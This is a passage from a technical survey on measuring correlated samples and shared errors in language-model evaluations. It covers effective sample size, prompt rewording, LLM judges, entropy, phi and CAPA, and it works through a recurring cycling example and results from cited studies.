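effective number of samples = VR / (1 + (R − 1)ρ_same + R(V − 1)ρ_cross)

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the same design effect for trials in education, where pupils are grouped into classrooms and classrooms into schools. Samples correspond to pupils, variants to classrooms and items to schools.

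If ρ_same is 0.6, the benefit of rewording depends on ρ_cross as follows:

| Samples of each item | Worth if ρ_cross = 0.5 | Worth if ρ_cross = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten of one wording | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Two of each of five wordings | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| One of each of ten wordings | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Unlimited samples of one wording | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited wordings | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Rewording the prompt raises the limit on the effective number of samples from 1/ρ_same to 1/ρ_cross. When the two correlations are close, as in the middle column, even an unlimited number of rewordings gains little over repeating one prompt. In both of the imaginary benchmarks above, ρ_same is 0.25, so ten repeats give 3.1 effective samples. Ten different wordings give ten effective samples in case A, where ρ_cross is 0, but 3.1 in case B, where ρ_cross is 0.25.

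The formula assumes each item gets its own random choice of wordings, but researchers often apply the same few templates to every item. If one template lowers scores across the whole benchmark, adding items will not average its effect away, and the formula will overstate the precision. Averaging over wordings also changes what the estimate describes. An operator who will use only one prompt needs that prompt's accuracy, which may differ from the average over ten wordings.

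Estimating ρ_same requires at least two samples from the same prompt, but estimating ρ_cross requires only one sample from each of two wordings, because the randomness in each sample is independent. The single runs in *Brittlebench* therefore allow a rough estimate of ρ_cross. In most open-weight models, about half of the variance lay between items, which implies a ρ_cross of roughly 0.5. Ordinary paraphrases would probably correlate more strongly than the heavily altered prompts in *Brittlebench*.

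### Ten ratings of the same item

People who use language models as judges often ask for several ratings of each item, assuming the errors will average out. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this assumption with seven open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Given a question and a response, each model decided whether the response agreed with a reference answer. These decisions were checked against human labels, which were treated as correct.

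In the test, each judge rated 250 items ten times with each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. VerifyBench, which has equal numbers of right and wrong responses, supplied 150 of the items. The other 100 came from a harder set in which most responses are wrong. Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for right and wrong responses. Otherwise an accurate judge's ratings would have seemed highly correlated simply because it accepts right responses and rejects wrong ones.

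On the balanced set, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across the 21 combinations of judge and prompt, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More ratings would hardly have helped. For Qwen3 1.7B, the least correlated judge on the standard prompt, the formula predicts that going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.81 to 1.89.

Consistent ratings did not indicate that a model was a good judge. On the balanced set with the standard prompt, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had a ρ of 0.885 but was barely more accurate than guessing. Gemma 4 26B had almost the same ρ, 0.878, and was the most accurate of the seven models.

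Ignoring the correlation can bias an estimate as well as make it look too precise. When there are no human labels, analysts can use a *latent class model*, which treats the true labels as unknown and infers the judge's error rates from how often its ratings agree. The standard version assumes that ratings of the same item are independent once the true label is given. Under that assumption, a judge that wrongly accepts 20% of wrong responses would accept the same wrong response ten times out of ten only about once in ten million cases, so ten acceptances look like near-proof that the response is right. But a judge with highly correlated ratings accepts some wrong responses every time. The standard model counts those responses as right, which makes the estimated error rate too low.

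Zhang and Martinez fitted this model in 42 settings, one for each combination of judge, prompt and set of items. It underestimated the judge's total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) in all 42, by a median of 0.31. Its 95% interval for the false acceptance rate excluded the value from the human labels in every setting.

The proposed fix is a *beta-binomial* model, which gives each item its own probability of acceptance. Among wrong responses, these probabilities vary around the judge's average false acceptance rate, and ρ determines how widely. Under this model, a judge can accept one wrong response every time and reject another every time without having a low error rate overall. On the balanced set, the new 95% intervals contained the actual false acceptance rate in 19 of 21 settings. Much of the improvement came from making the intervals about twelve times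 wider, with an average width of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, which reflects how little information the ratings contain.

The repair needs at least five ratings per item. With four, two different sets of error rates can explain the same ratings equally well. It also needs a judge that accepts right responses more often than wrong ones. Without human labels, the ratings can't be used to distinguish a good judge from one whose verdicts are reversed. In seven settings on the harder set, all with the reference answer removed from the prompt, the judges accepted wrong responses more often than right ones. In those settings, the intervals missed both error rates every time.

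Very high correlation is another obstacle, because at ρ = 1 ten ratings contain no more information than one. Zhang and Martinez simulated judges with a true total error rate of 0.25 and ten ratings per item. The intervals contained the true value in 95% of simulations at ρ = 0.25, but in only 56% at ρ = 0.75 and 36% at ρ = 0.9. The repair is needed most at high correlations, but it is also least reliable there, and most of the judges on the standard prompt had correlations above 0.7.

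These figures don't show whether rewording would help, because Zhang and Martinez never combine ratings from different prompts. All of their values of ρ are therefore same-prompt correlations. Their only comparison between prompts tests the effect of adding a request to rate the item's difficulty. This addition changed the number of acceptances by more than two out of ten on 1.2% and 2.0% of items for the two largest judges, and on 22.1% and 20.8% for the two smallest. The large judges' decisions were nearly unchanged, which suggests that their ρ_cross for such a small addition would be close to their ρ_same. Zhang and Martinez have released the ratings, so other researchers could calculate ρ_cross.

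The beta-binomial approach also suits safety tests that look for rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends it over the approximation of putting the effective number of samples into a formula for independent trials. The paper discusses a test that flagged 4 of 328 prompts after sampling five responses to each, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to a failure. Users are affected by the failure rate per response, which is unknown because the developer did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were bad.

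### Independent draws with correlated results

High values of ρ can arise without samples influencing each other, because a model's chance of success differs from problem to problem. Bay and Yearick tested for such influence by re-analysing answers from a small Llama model, which had answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times in each of five separate sessions. If conditions varied between sessions, the model's success rate on a problem would change by more than chance allows. The correlation from such changes was about 0.0007, while the overall correlation between two answers to the same problem was 0.40, so nearly all of it came from the differences between problems.

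They also estimated ρ from the logs that Brown and colleagues had collected in 2024, with 10,000 samples per problem:

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy | ρ, with 95% interval | Most that repeats can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 77% | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) | 2.1 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 93% | 0.41 (0.24–0.54) | 2.5 |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 27% | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 2.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 48% | 0.61 (0.54–0.66) | 1.6 |

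Ten thousand attempts at one problem gave about as much information about a model's accuracy on problems of this kind as two attempts at different problems. The models are old, and the larger one had a higher ρ on one benchmark and possibly a lower ρ on the other, so the table gives little basis for predicting ρ in current models. Bay and Yearick interpret ρ as the spread of difficulty between problems, but each problem had only one wording, so some of that spread may come from the wording.

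The same method works for answers that can be nearly right. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The study collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open-weight models and measured errors in orders of magnitude, so that an answer ten times too large has an error of 1. It split the variance of these errors into a part that all of a model's answers to a question share and a part that varies from one answer to the next.

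For the median model, the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance. Two answers from the same model therefore had a correlation of 0.906, and thirty answers were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers on a logarithmic scale reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by 74% to 79% if the errors on each question had been equally likely to be too high or too low. Like Bay and Yearick, they found almost no dependence between answers beyond what the question and the run explained.

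Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty answers from thirty such models would be equivalent to 1.65 independent answers, compared with 1.10. Even so, no mixture of models beat a group made up only of the most accurate one.

In the same study, some models answered in several runs with different versions of the prompt, and differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the variance in six models. In another test, giving each model in a team of five its own template for breaking the problem into parts reduced the team's error by 4.6%, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for the number of prompt changes tested. Both results suggest a modest gap between ρ_same and ρ_cross. All the models had 72 billion parameters or fewer and ran without extended reasoning, so frontier models may behave differently.

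Fortuna and Bertalanič warn against treating a low ρ as an improvement in itself, because making each answer noisier also lowers it. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 9 and the remaining error a variance of 1. Then ρ is 0.9, ten answers are worth 1.1 independent ones, and their average has an error variance of 9.1. If a higher temperature raises the remaining variance to 9, ρ falls to 0.5 and ten answers are worth 1.8 independent ones, but the error variance of their average rises to 9.9. In their temperature test, answers at T = 1 varied about four times as much as at T = 0.4, yet the error of a team of ten changed by about 1% at most.

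### Goals for which repeats still help

The effective number of samples describes how well a set of results estimates an average over the wider population of items from which the benchmark is selected. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of error in such an estimate. *Data noise* comes from the choice of these questions over other equally suitable ones. *Prediction noise* comes from the model's varying answers to the same question, so repeating questions reduces only this kind.

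If the 40 items are all that matters, there is no data noise, and repeats keep paying. Suppose a model has an average accuracy of 50% and ρ is 0.5. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Samples of each of 40 items | As an estimate for all such items | As an estimate for these 40 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

With 100 samples per item, the score on these 40 items is very precise, but the estimate for other items of the same kind is barely more precise than with five samples per item. Wang argues that most benchmarks are meant to measure a general ability, which makes the middle column the relevant one. Exceptions include a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance and a list of important open problems.

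For a single item with a fixed prompt, ρ has no bearing at all, and 100 samples are worth 100 for estimating the model's success rate on that prompt. Estimating the success rate on one item across all its wordings is different, because samples of the same wording share that wording's effect. Their correlation, once the item is fixed, is on average

(ρ_same − ρ_cross) / (1 − ρ_cross)

At ρ_same = 0.6 and ρ_cross = 0.2, this is 0.5, so ten repeats of one wording are equivalent to 1.8 independent samples, while ten random wordings are equivalent to the full ten. For estimating the average over all items, those ten random wordings are equivalent to only 3.6.

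Comparisons between models also need a different calculation. When two models answer the same questions, both tend to do worse on the hard ones, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared difficulty. The remainder is often mostly prediction noise, which repeats reduce. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models' scores have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem reduces this to about 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

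Applying the design effect to such a comparison would therefore be a mistake. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name individual people in their answers, had four models answer 120 prompts five times each. With a ρ of 0.258, the 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent responses for comparing groups of prompts. The shared prompts made comparisons between the four models more precise, so the study compared the models' responses within each prompt. Similarly, eight versions of Gemini answered the same prompts in *The Granularity Gap*, so the factor of 2.3 describes the precision of an overall average, and the differences between the models may be more precise than it implies. To plan or check a comparison of this kind, *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) calculates ρ from the differences between two conditions on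 each task and uses it in the usual formula.

Repeated samples can still help find a correct answer when ρ is high. In case B, the model has a 40% chance of answering correctly on half of the items and no chance on the rest. On another benchmark, it might have a 60% chance on one item in five and a 10% chance on the others. Both benchmarks have an average accuracy of 20% and a ρ of 0.25, so ten samples of an item are worth 3.1 independent samples for estimating that average. But with a verifier and fifty samples per item, the model would solve only half of the items in case B and more than 99% of those in the other benchmark.

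## Measures of shared wrong answers and similar outputs

The correlations in the previous section treat every sample as right or wrong, so two different wrong answers count as the same result. This is enough for estimating an error rate, but not for predicting a majority vote, where identical wrong answers do much more harm than scattered ones. These correlations also require an answer key, which is not always available. Other measures compare the answers themselves or the text around them.

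In the cycling problem from earlier, Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile ride and again 15 miles before the end, so the stops are 25 miles apart. Suppose a model answers two variants of this item as follows:

| Answer | Variant 1 | Variant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 40 miles (subtracts only the first 20) | 60% | 15% |
| B: 45 miles (subtracts only the last 15) | 25% | 10% |
| C: 25 miles (correct) | 15% | 75% |

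### How often two samples agree

The *same-answer probability* is the chance that two samples give the same answer. If p(a) is the probability of answer a, then

same-answer probability = sum of p(a)² over all answers

For variant 1, the same-answer probability is 0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 0.445. The *effective number of answers* is one divided by this probability, here about 2.25. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) notes that K equally likely possibilities give an effective number of K, so the answers to variant 1 are about as varied as 2.25 equally likely ones. The effective number of samples is a different measure, which concerns the precision of an average.

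In practice, p(a) has to be estimated from a limited number of samples. Suppose ten samples give A six times, B three times and C once. They form 90 ordered pairs, of which 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 36 match, so the estimate is 0.40. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026), which counts how often two runs of a model begin with the same text, uses this method and shows that it is correct on average. Squaring the observed shares gives 0.46 instead, because it also pairs each sample with itself. According to a formula in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), squaring overestimates the same-answer probability by a factor of

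1 + (effective number of answers − 1) / (number of samples)

With ten samples of variant 1, the factor is 1.12, so the estimate would average 0.50 instead of 0.445. The pair-counting method gives an infinite effective number of answers when no two samples match. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* reports the number of samples instead in such cases, which is only a convention.

Neither quantity requires an answer key, but neither shows whether the samples agree on a correct answer or a wrong one. For example, variant 2 has a same-answer probability of 0.595 and an effective number of answers of 1.68. Its samples repeat each other more than variant 1's do, mostly because more of them are correct.

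### Telling a new attempt from a repeat

The same calculation works for one sample from each variant:

agreement across variants = sum of p1(a) × p2(a) over all answers

Here p1 and p2 are the answer probabilities under the two variants. The agreement is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.75, or about 0.23. If variant 2 had the same answer probabilities as variant 1, the agreement would have been 0.445. The rewording roughly halved it, so variant 2 acted as a new attempt rather than a repeat. If the two figures were consistently equal across items, rewording would probably add no more variety than asking again in the same words.

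The comparison is safer with the repeat agreement of both variants. A wording that always produced A would agree with variant 1 60% of the time, more often than variant 1 agrees with itself, even though it never gives the right answer. Averaging the two repeat figures avoids this problem, because

average repeat agreement − agreement across variants = ½ × sum of (p1(a) − p2(a))²

The right-hand side is zero only if the two variants have identical answer probabilities. For variants 1 and 2, it is 0.52 − 0.23 = 0.29.

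Squaring the observed answer shares overstates agreement within a variant, because it pairs each sample with itself, but does not overstate agreement across variants. With ten samples per variant, a rewording that changed nothing would therefore show agreement of about 0.50 within variants and 0.445 across them, and would appear to change the answers slightly.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) applied this comparison to 25 models that judge other models' outputs. The study presented 880 items under two wordings of the instructions and also repeated the prompts unchanged. Rewording reduced agreement by about 6 percentage points more than repetition did when the judges decided whether a statement was true, and by 18 points more when they rated a summary's coherence from one to five. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the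 prompt was repeated and 79.2% when it was reworded. Its true-or-false verdicts matched 100% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 95.6% when it was reworded. The second wording was therefore much more redundant for true-or-false questions than for coherence ratings.

A small gap between agreement on repeated prompts and agreement on reworded ones is harder to interpret when repeats already disagree. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating only 67% of the time on a repeated prompt and 62% on a reworded one. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where repeat agreement is below 90%, because random variation can hide the effect of wording. In a pilot, a wrong setting made repeats so noisy that this effect disappeared. The small gap is still useful for choosing between repeating and rewording, because repeats vary nearly as much as reworded prompts at the setting where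 the gap was measured.

A variant that gives different answers may be no more accurate. Suppose a third variant gives A 25% of the time, the correct answer C 15% of the time, and a new wrong answer, D, 60% of the time. It agrees with variant 1 only 17% of the time, less often than variant 2 does, but is no more likely than variant 1 to be right.

### Entropy of answers and meanings

*Answer entropy* is another measure of how varied the answers are:

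answer entropy = − sum of p(a) × log₂ p(a) over all answers

Entropy is zero when every sample gives the same answer, and at most 1.58 bits when there are three possible answers. Variant 1 has an entropy of 1.35 bits and variant 2 has 1.05. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a second effective number of answers, which is 2.55 for variant 1. This is larger than the first effective number, 2.25, because entropy gives rare answers more weight. Entropy estimates from few samples tend to be too low, since rare answers may not appear.

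People mostly use entropy to find answers that are likely to be wrong. In *Diversity Measures*, Ngu, Lee and Shakarian (2023) tested entropy and Gini impurity (one minus the same-answer probability) for this purpose on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They wrote 20 prompts with different worked examples, sampled each prompt repeatedly, and for each question used the answer from the prompt with the lowest entropy. This beat 19 of the 20 prompts on common-sense questions and on arithmetic word problems. It did slightly worse than the average prompt on a task that involved joining the last letters of words. Every prompt failed more than half the time on that task, so when a prompt's samples mostly agreed, they often agreed on a wrong answer.

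Counting matching answers works well for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for free text, where "40 miles" and "they are forty miles apart" are the same answer. *Semantic entropy* groups samples that have the same meaning, for example by testing whether each answer implies the other, and applies the entropy formula to the groups' shares of the samples. The result depends on the quality of the grouping. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample has a semantic entropy of zero.

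Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly such mistakes affect error detection. They drew 15 samples per question and separated errors that were the same in every sample from errors that varied. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four models and two sets of questions, that chance was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for errors that were always the same. It can fall below 0.5 because errors that are always the same have no variation by definition, while samples of a correct answer sometimes differ.

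Among the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models in the study, larger ones made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that were the same in every sample. Both families are old, and the study does not show whether the trend continued in newer models.

### Counting only the errors

With an answer key, it is possible to leave out agreement on correct answers. Let w1 and w2 be the probabilities that each variant gives a wrong answer, and let S be the probability that both give the same wrong answer. S is the sum of p1(a) × p2(a) over the wrong answers only. Three measures combine these quantities in different ways:

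double-fault rate = w1 × w2

agreement when both are wrong = S / (w1 × w2)

correlated wrong-answer agreement = S / (1 − (1 − w1)(1 − w2))

The double-fault rate is the probability that both samples in a pair are wrong. Agreement when both are wrong is the share of those cases in which the wrong answers match. Correlated wrong-answer agreement is the number of pairs with matching wrong answers divided by the number of pairs with at least one error. For a whole benchmark, each measure is the sum of its numerators over all items divided by the sum of its denominators.

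| | Variant 1 twice | Variant 1, then variant 2 | Variant 2 twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 0.445 | 0.23 | 0.595 |
| Both wrong (double-fault rate) | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Correlated wrong-answer agreement | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Using variant 2 for the second sample cuts the double-fault rate from 72% to 21%, but agreement when both are wrong hardly changes. The model makes fewer errors under variant 2, but they are mostly the same errors. When a verifier is available, the double-fault rate is the relevant measure, because one minus this rate is the probability that at least one of the two samples is correct. Two samples of variant 2 have the highest probability, 94%, even though they agree with each other most often.

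The double-fault rate does not measure whether the wrong answers match, and it rises with the error rate even when failures are unrelated. Agreement when both prompts are wrong does measure whether the answers match, but not how often errors happen.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found a real case of the two measures moving in opposite directions. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem in each mode and used the pair-counting method to measure how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, reasoning raised the match rate from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The rate rose in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks.

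Reasoning also prevented many errors. The average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%, so the figures with and without reasoning came from different sets of problems. To check that this did not explain the result, Althoubi repeated the analysis on problems where both modes had produced at least two wrong answers. The figure rose in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems, which suggests that reasoning made the remaining errors more alike.

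### How often different models make the same mistake

The largest study of matching errors compared models, using one prompt per question. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed over 350 models using answers from two public leaderboards and a test of screening job applicants. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

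Pairs of models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors than other pairs. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

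Random choice is an imperfect baseline for these results because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In the cycling problem, forgetting the last 15 miles might be an easier mistake than forgetting the first 20, so two unrelated models could both favour 40 over 45 and match more than half of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Models do often make the same mistakes, but part of the 60% agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models.

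Models that all get a question wrong may still give different answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models it compared got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100% across questions.

Tan and colleagues report that errors rarely overlap between models. Of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, because it includes questions that the larger Llama model answered correctly, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues' questions also had free-text answers, which offer many more ways to be wrong than three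 options do. A second model can therefore correct many of the first model's errors, even if the two often give the same wrong answer when both fail.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, introduced correlated wrong-answer agreement and a correction that allows for tempting wrong answers. To find the level expected by chance, they multiply two quantities. One is the probability that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, if they fail independently. The other is how often the wrong answers of all the remaining models match on the same questions. They then calculate

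corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose other models' wrong answers to the cycling problem match half the time. The expected agreement between variants 1 and 2 is then 0.12, close to the observed 0.13, so the corrected value is only 0.01. The two variants' wrong answers match about as often as their error rates and the question would lead us to expect. Even after correction, a high value can mean that two models fail on the same questions, give the same wrong answers, or both. Tieman and Markou say that separating these two effects would be a useful next step.

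### What the phi coefficient leaves out

The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two columns of right-or-wrong results. Across many items,

phi = (share both wrong − e1 × e2) / √(e1(1 − e1) × e2(1 − e2))

where e1 and e2 are the two error rates over all the items. With one sample per item from each of two variants, phi estimates the cross-prompt correlation, a form of intraclass correlation. It depends on differences between items, so the cycling problem alone cannot illustrate it.

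*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports phi for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average phi between two models was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were right on 290 of 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had failed independently at the same error rates, all nine would have been right on about 29 items and almost never all wrong.

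Phi does not distinguish between identical and different mistakes. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), most of them from the company Omni Calculator, gave five models 500 everyday calculations and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65. One question asked for the balance after 18 months on a $50,000 deposit with 5% annual interest, compounded weekly. The correct answer was $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave $53,906.50 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave $53,890.45. Phi treats these as matching failures, but a vote among the three models would have tied, and the user would have seen from the disagreement that something was wrong.

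Phi can also be low because two prompts have different error rates. If one prompt fails on 85% of items and another on 25%, phi cannot exceed 0.24, even if the first fails on every item that the second fails on. In that case the first prompt adds no solved items, although the modest phi suggests that it might.

### Chance-adjusted error overlap

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will usually agree, even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure of chance-adjusted error overlap, CAPA, takes the probabilities that two models give to the options of a multiple-choice question. It is

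CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the sum of p1(a) × p2(a), averaged over the questions. Chance agreement assumes that each model is right at its average rate and otherwise picks a wrong option at random:

chance agreement = m1 × m2 + (1 − m1)(1 − m2) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here m1 and m2 are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. A score of zero means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. If only the chosen options are available, the formula assigns each a probability of 1.

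For variants 1 and 2 of the cycling problem, observed agreement is 0.2275 and chance agreement is 0.21875, so CAPA is 0.01. For two samples from variant 1, CAPA is 0.10. Both values are small, even though variant 1 gives the same wrong answer twice 42% of the time. Chance alone produces frequent matches when accuracy is 15% and there are only two possible wrong answers.

An earlier measure, called error consistency, compares only whether models are right or wrong, so it gives a perfect similarity score to two models that are always wrong in different ways. CAPA avoids this by comparing their answers. But it also counts shared successes, even though its description uses the word "error". If two models always solve the same half of a set of ten-option questions and never choose the same wrong option on the rest, CAPA is 0.31, whereas correlated wrong-answer agreement is zero. Tieman and Markou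 chose their measure for this reason. CAPA also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, as does the comparison with random choice in Kim and colleagues' study.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether model judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to them, and the relationship remained after controlling for the judged models' accuracy. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, as Kim and colleagues did.

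### When similar texts carry different answers

Some measures compare whole texts without extracting an answer. An *embedding* represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Comparing embeddings requires no answer key and works for open-ended writing, where there may be no single answer to compare.

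Text similarity can be badly misleading for questions with a right answer. "The stops are 40 miles apart" and "The stops are 25 miles apart" are nearly the same text, but only the second is correct. "Take the first 20 miles away from 60 and you get the gap" looks quite different from the first answer but contains the same error. Ngu and colleagues found that choosing prompts by the similarity of their outputs' embeddings did 18% worse than the average prompt on arithmetic word problems, where choosing by entropy had worked well. They suggest that a change such as a missing minus sign makes an answer completely different but barely moves its embedding.

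Differences in the style of a text may still say something about the model that wrote it. Tieman and Markou tested whether models that write differently also fail differently. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and compared the responses using a data compressor. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

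distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

When two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone, so the distance between them is small. Some of the distance comes from how often each character appears. To remove this part, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every text, measured the distances again and subtracted the part of the original distances that could be predicted from the shuffled ones.

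The same models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. On all ten, pairs of models with a larger remaining distance shared fewer wrong answers, after allowing for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). Corrected wrong-answer agreement averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in meaning, measured with embeddings, had almost no relationship with shared errors after allowing for accuracy.

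The correlation of −0.22 is weak and accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation in the pairs' ranks. It also depends on the correction for character frequencies. Without that correction, pairs whose texts differed more shared slightly more wrong answers. The study compared different models on the same prompts, so it does not show whether the method can predict which rewordings of a prompt will fail together.

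### Comparing prompts before sampling

Text measures can also compare prompts before anyone pays for a sample. Hu, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Dipper*, choose sets of prompts by their *semantic volume*, which is

semantic volume = log det(R Rᵀ)

Each row of R is the embedding of one prompt, scaled to length 1, and det is the determinant. The determinant equals the squared volume of the box that the embeddings span, so prompts whose embeddings point in different directions score higher. For two prompts with cosine similarity s, the formula reduces to log(1 − s²), which is −0.29 at s = 0.5, −1.66 at s = 0.9, and minus infinity for two identical prompts.

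Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200 prompts that suggest different ways of reasoning, then selected small sets that combined a large volume with high accuracy on practice questions. On competition mathematics, a 1.5-billion-parameter model given three selected prompts beat a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Because the selection also rewarded accuracy, this result does not show how much the prompts' variety contributed. Volume depends only on the prompts, so two prompts can be far apart and still lead to the same wrong answer.

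The *Vendi score* turns a set of similarities into an effective number of different texts. It starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of n texts, with 1 for each text compared with itself, and divides every entry by n. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of this table, the score is

Vendi score = exp(− sum of λ × ln λ)

Two texts with a similarity of 0.9 count as 1.22 texts, and two with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.75. If similarity is 1 for matching answers and 0 for all others, the eigenvalues are the shares of the answers. The score for a large set of samples from variant 1 is then 2.55, the same effective number that entropy gives. If embeddings replace exact matches, the score has the same problem with small changes that make an answer wrong.

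Searching for exact duplicates is the simplest and most dependable text comparison, because identical prompts are certain to be repeats. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) asked a model for two rewordings of each of 200 questions. For 138 of the questions, the model returned the same rewording twice. When the prompts differ, their answers still need to be compared.

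### Matching the measure to the goal

| Goal | Measure | Input | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate an error rate | Phi coefficient | Right-or-wrong results on many items | Whether wrong answers match |
| Find a correct answer with a verifier | Double-fault rate | Right-or-wrong results | Whether wrong answers match |
| Catch unsafe content with two checks | Double-fault rate on unsafe items | Verdicts and correct labels | False alarms |
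| Choose an answer by majority vote | Agreement when both are wrong, together with the error rates | Answers and a key | How answers split among more than two samples |
| Find pairs of prompts or models that fail in the same way | Correlated wrong-answer agreement | Answers and a key | Whether it is high because errors coincide or because they match |
| Compare the similarity of models with different accuracy | Chance-adjusted error overlap | Option probabilities or choices, and a key | Whether agreement comes from errors or successes |
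| Decide whether rewording adds anything to repeating | Same-answer probability within and across variants | Answers | Whether the new answers are better |
| Flag doubtful answers without a key | Answer entropy, or semantic entropy for free text | Answers | Errors that every sample repeats |
| Compare the variety of open-ended outputs | Embedding similarity or Vendi score | Output texts | Small changes that make an answer wrong |
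| Screen prompts before sampling | Duplicate check, then semantic volume | Prompts | Whether different prompts lead to different answers |

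## Correlated failures and pass@k

Pass@k is one minus the probability that all k samples fail, averaged over items. When k = 2, that failure probability is the double-fault rate. Correlation between samples lowers pass@k, often by a lot. But pass@k keeps rising with k as long as the model has some chance on the items it has not yet solved, even though the effective number of samples has a ceiling.

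### Estimating pass@k from a log

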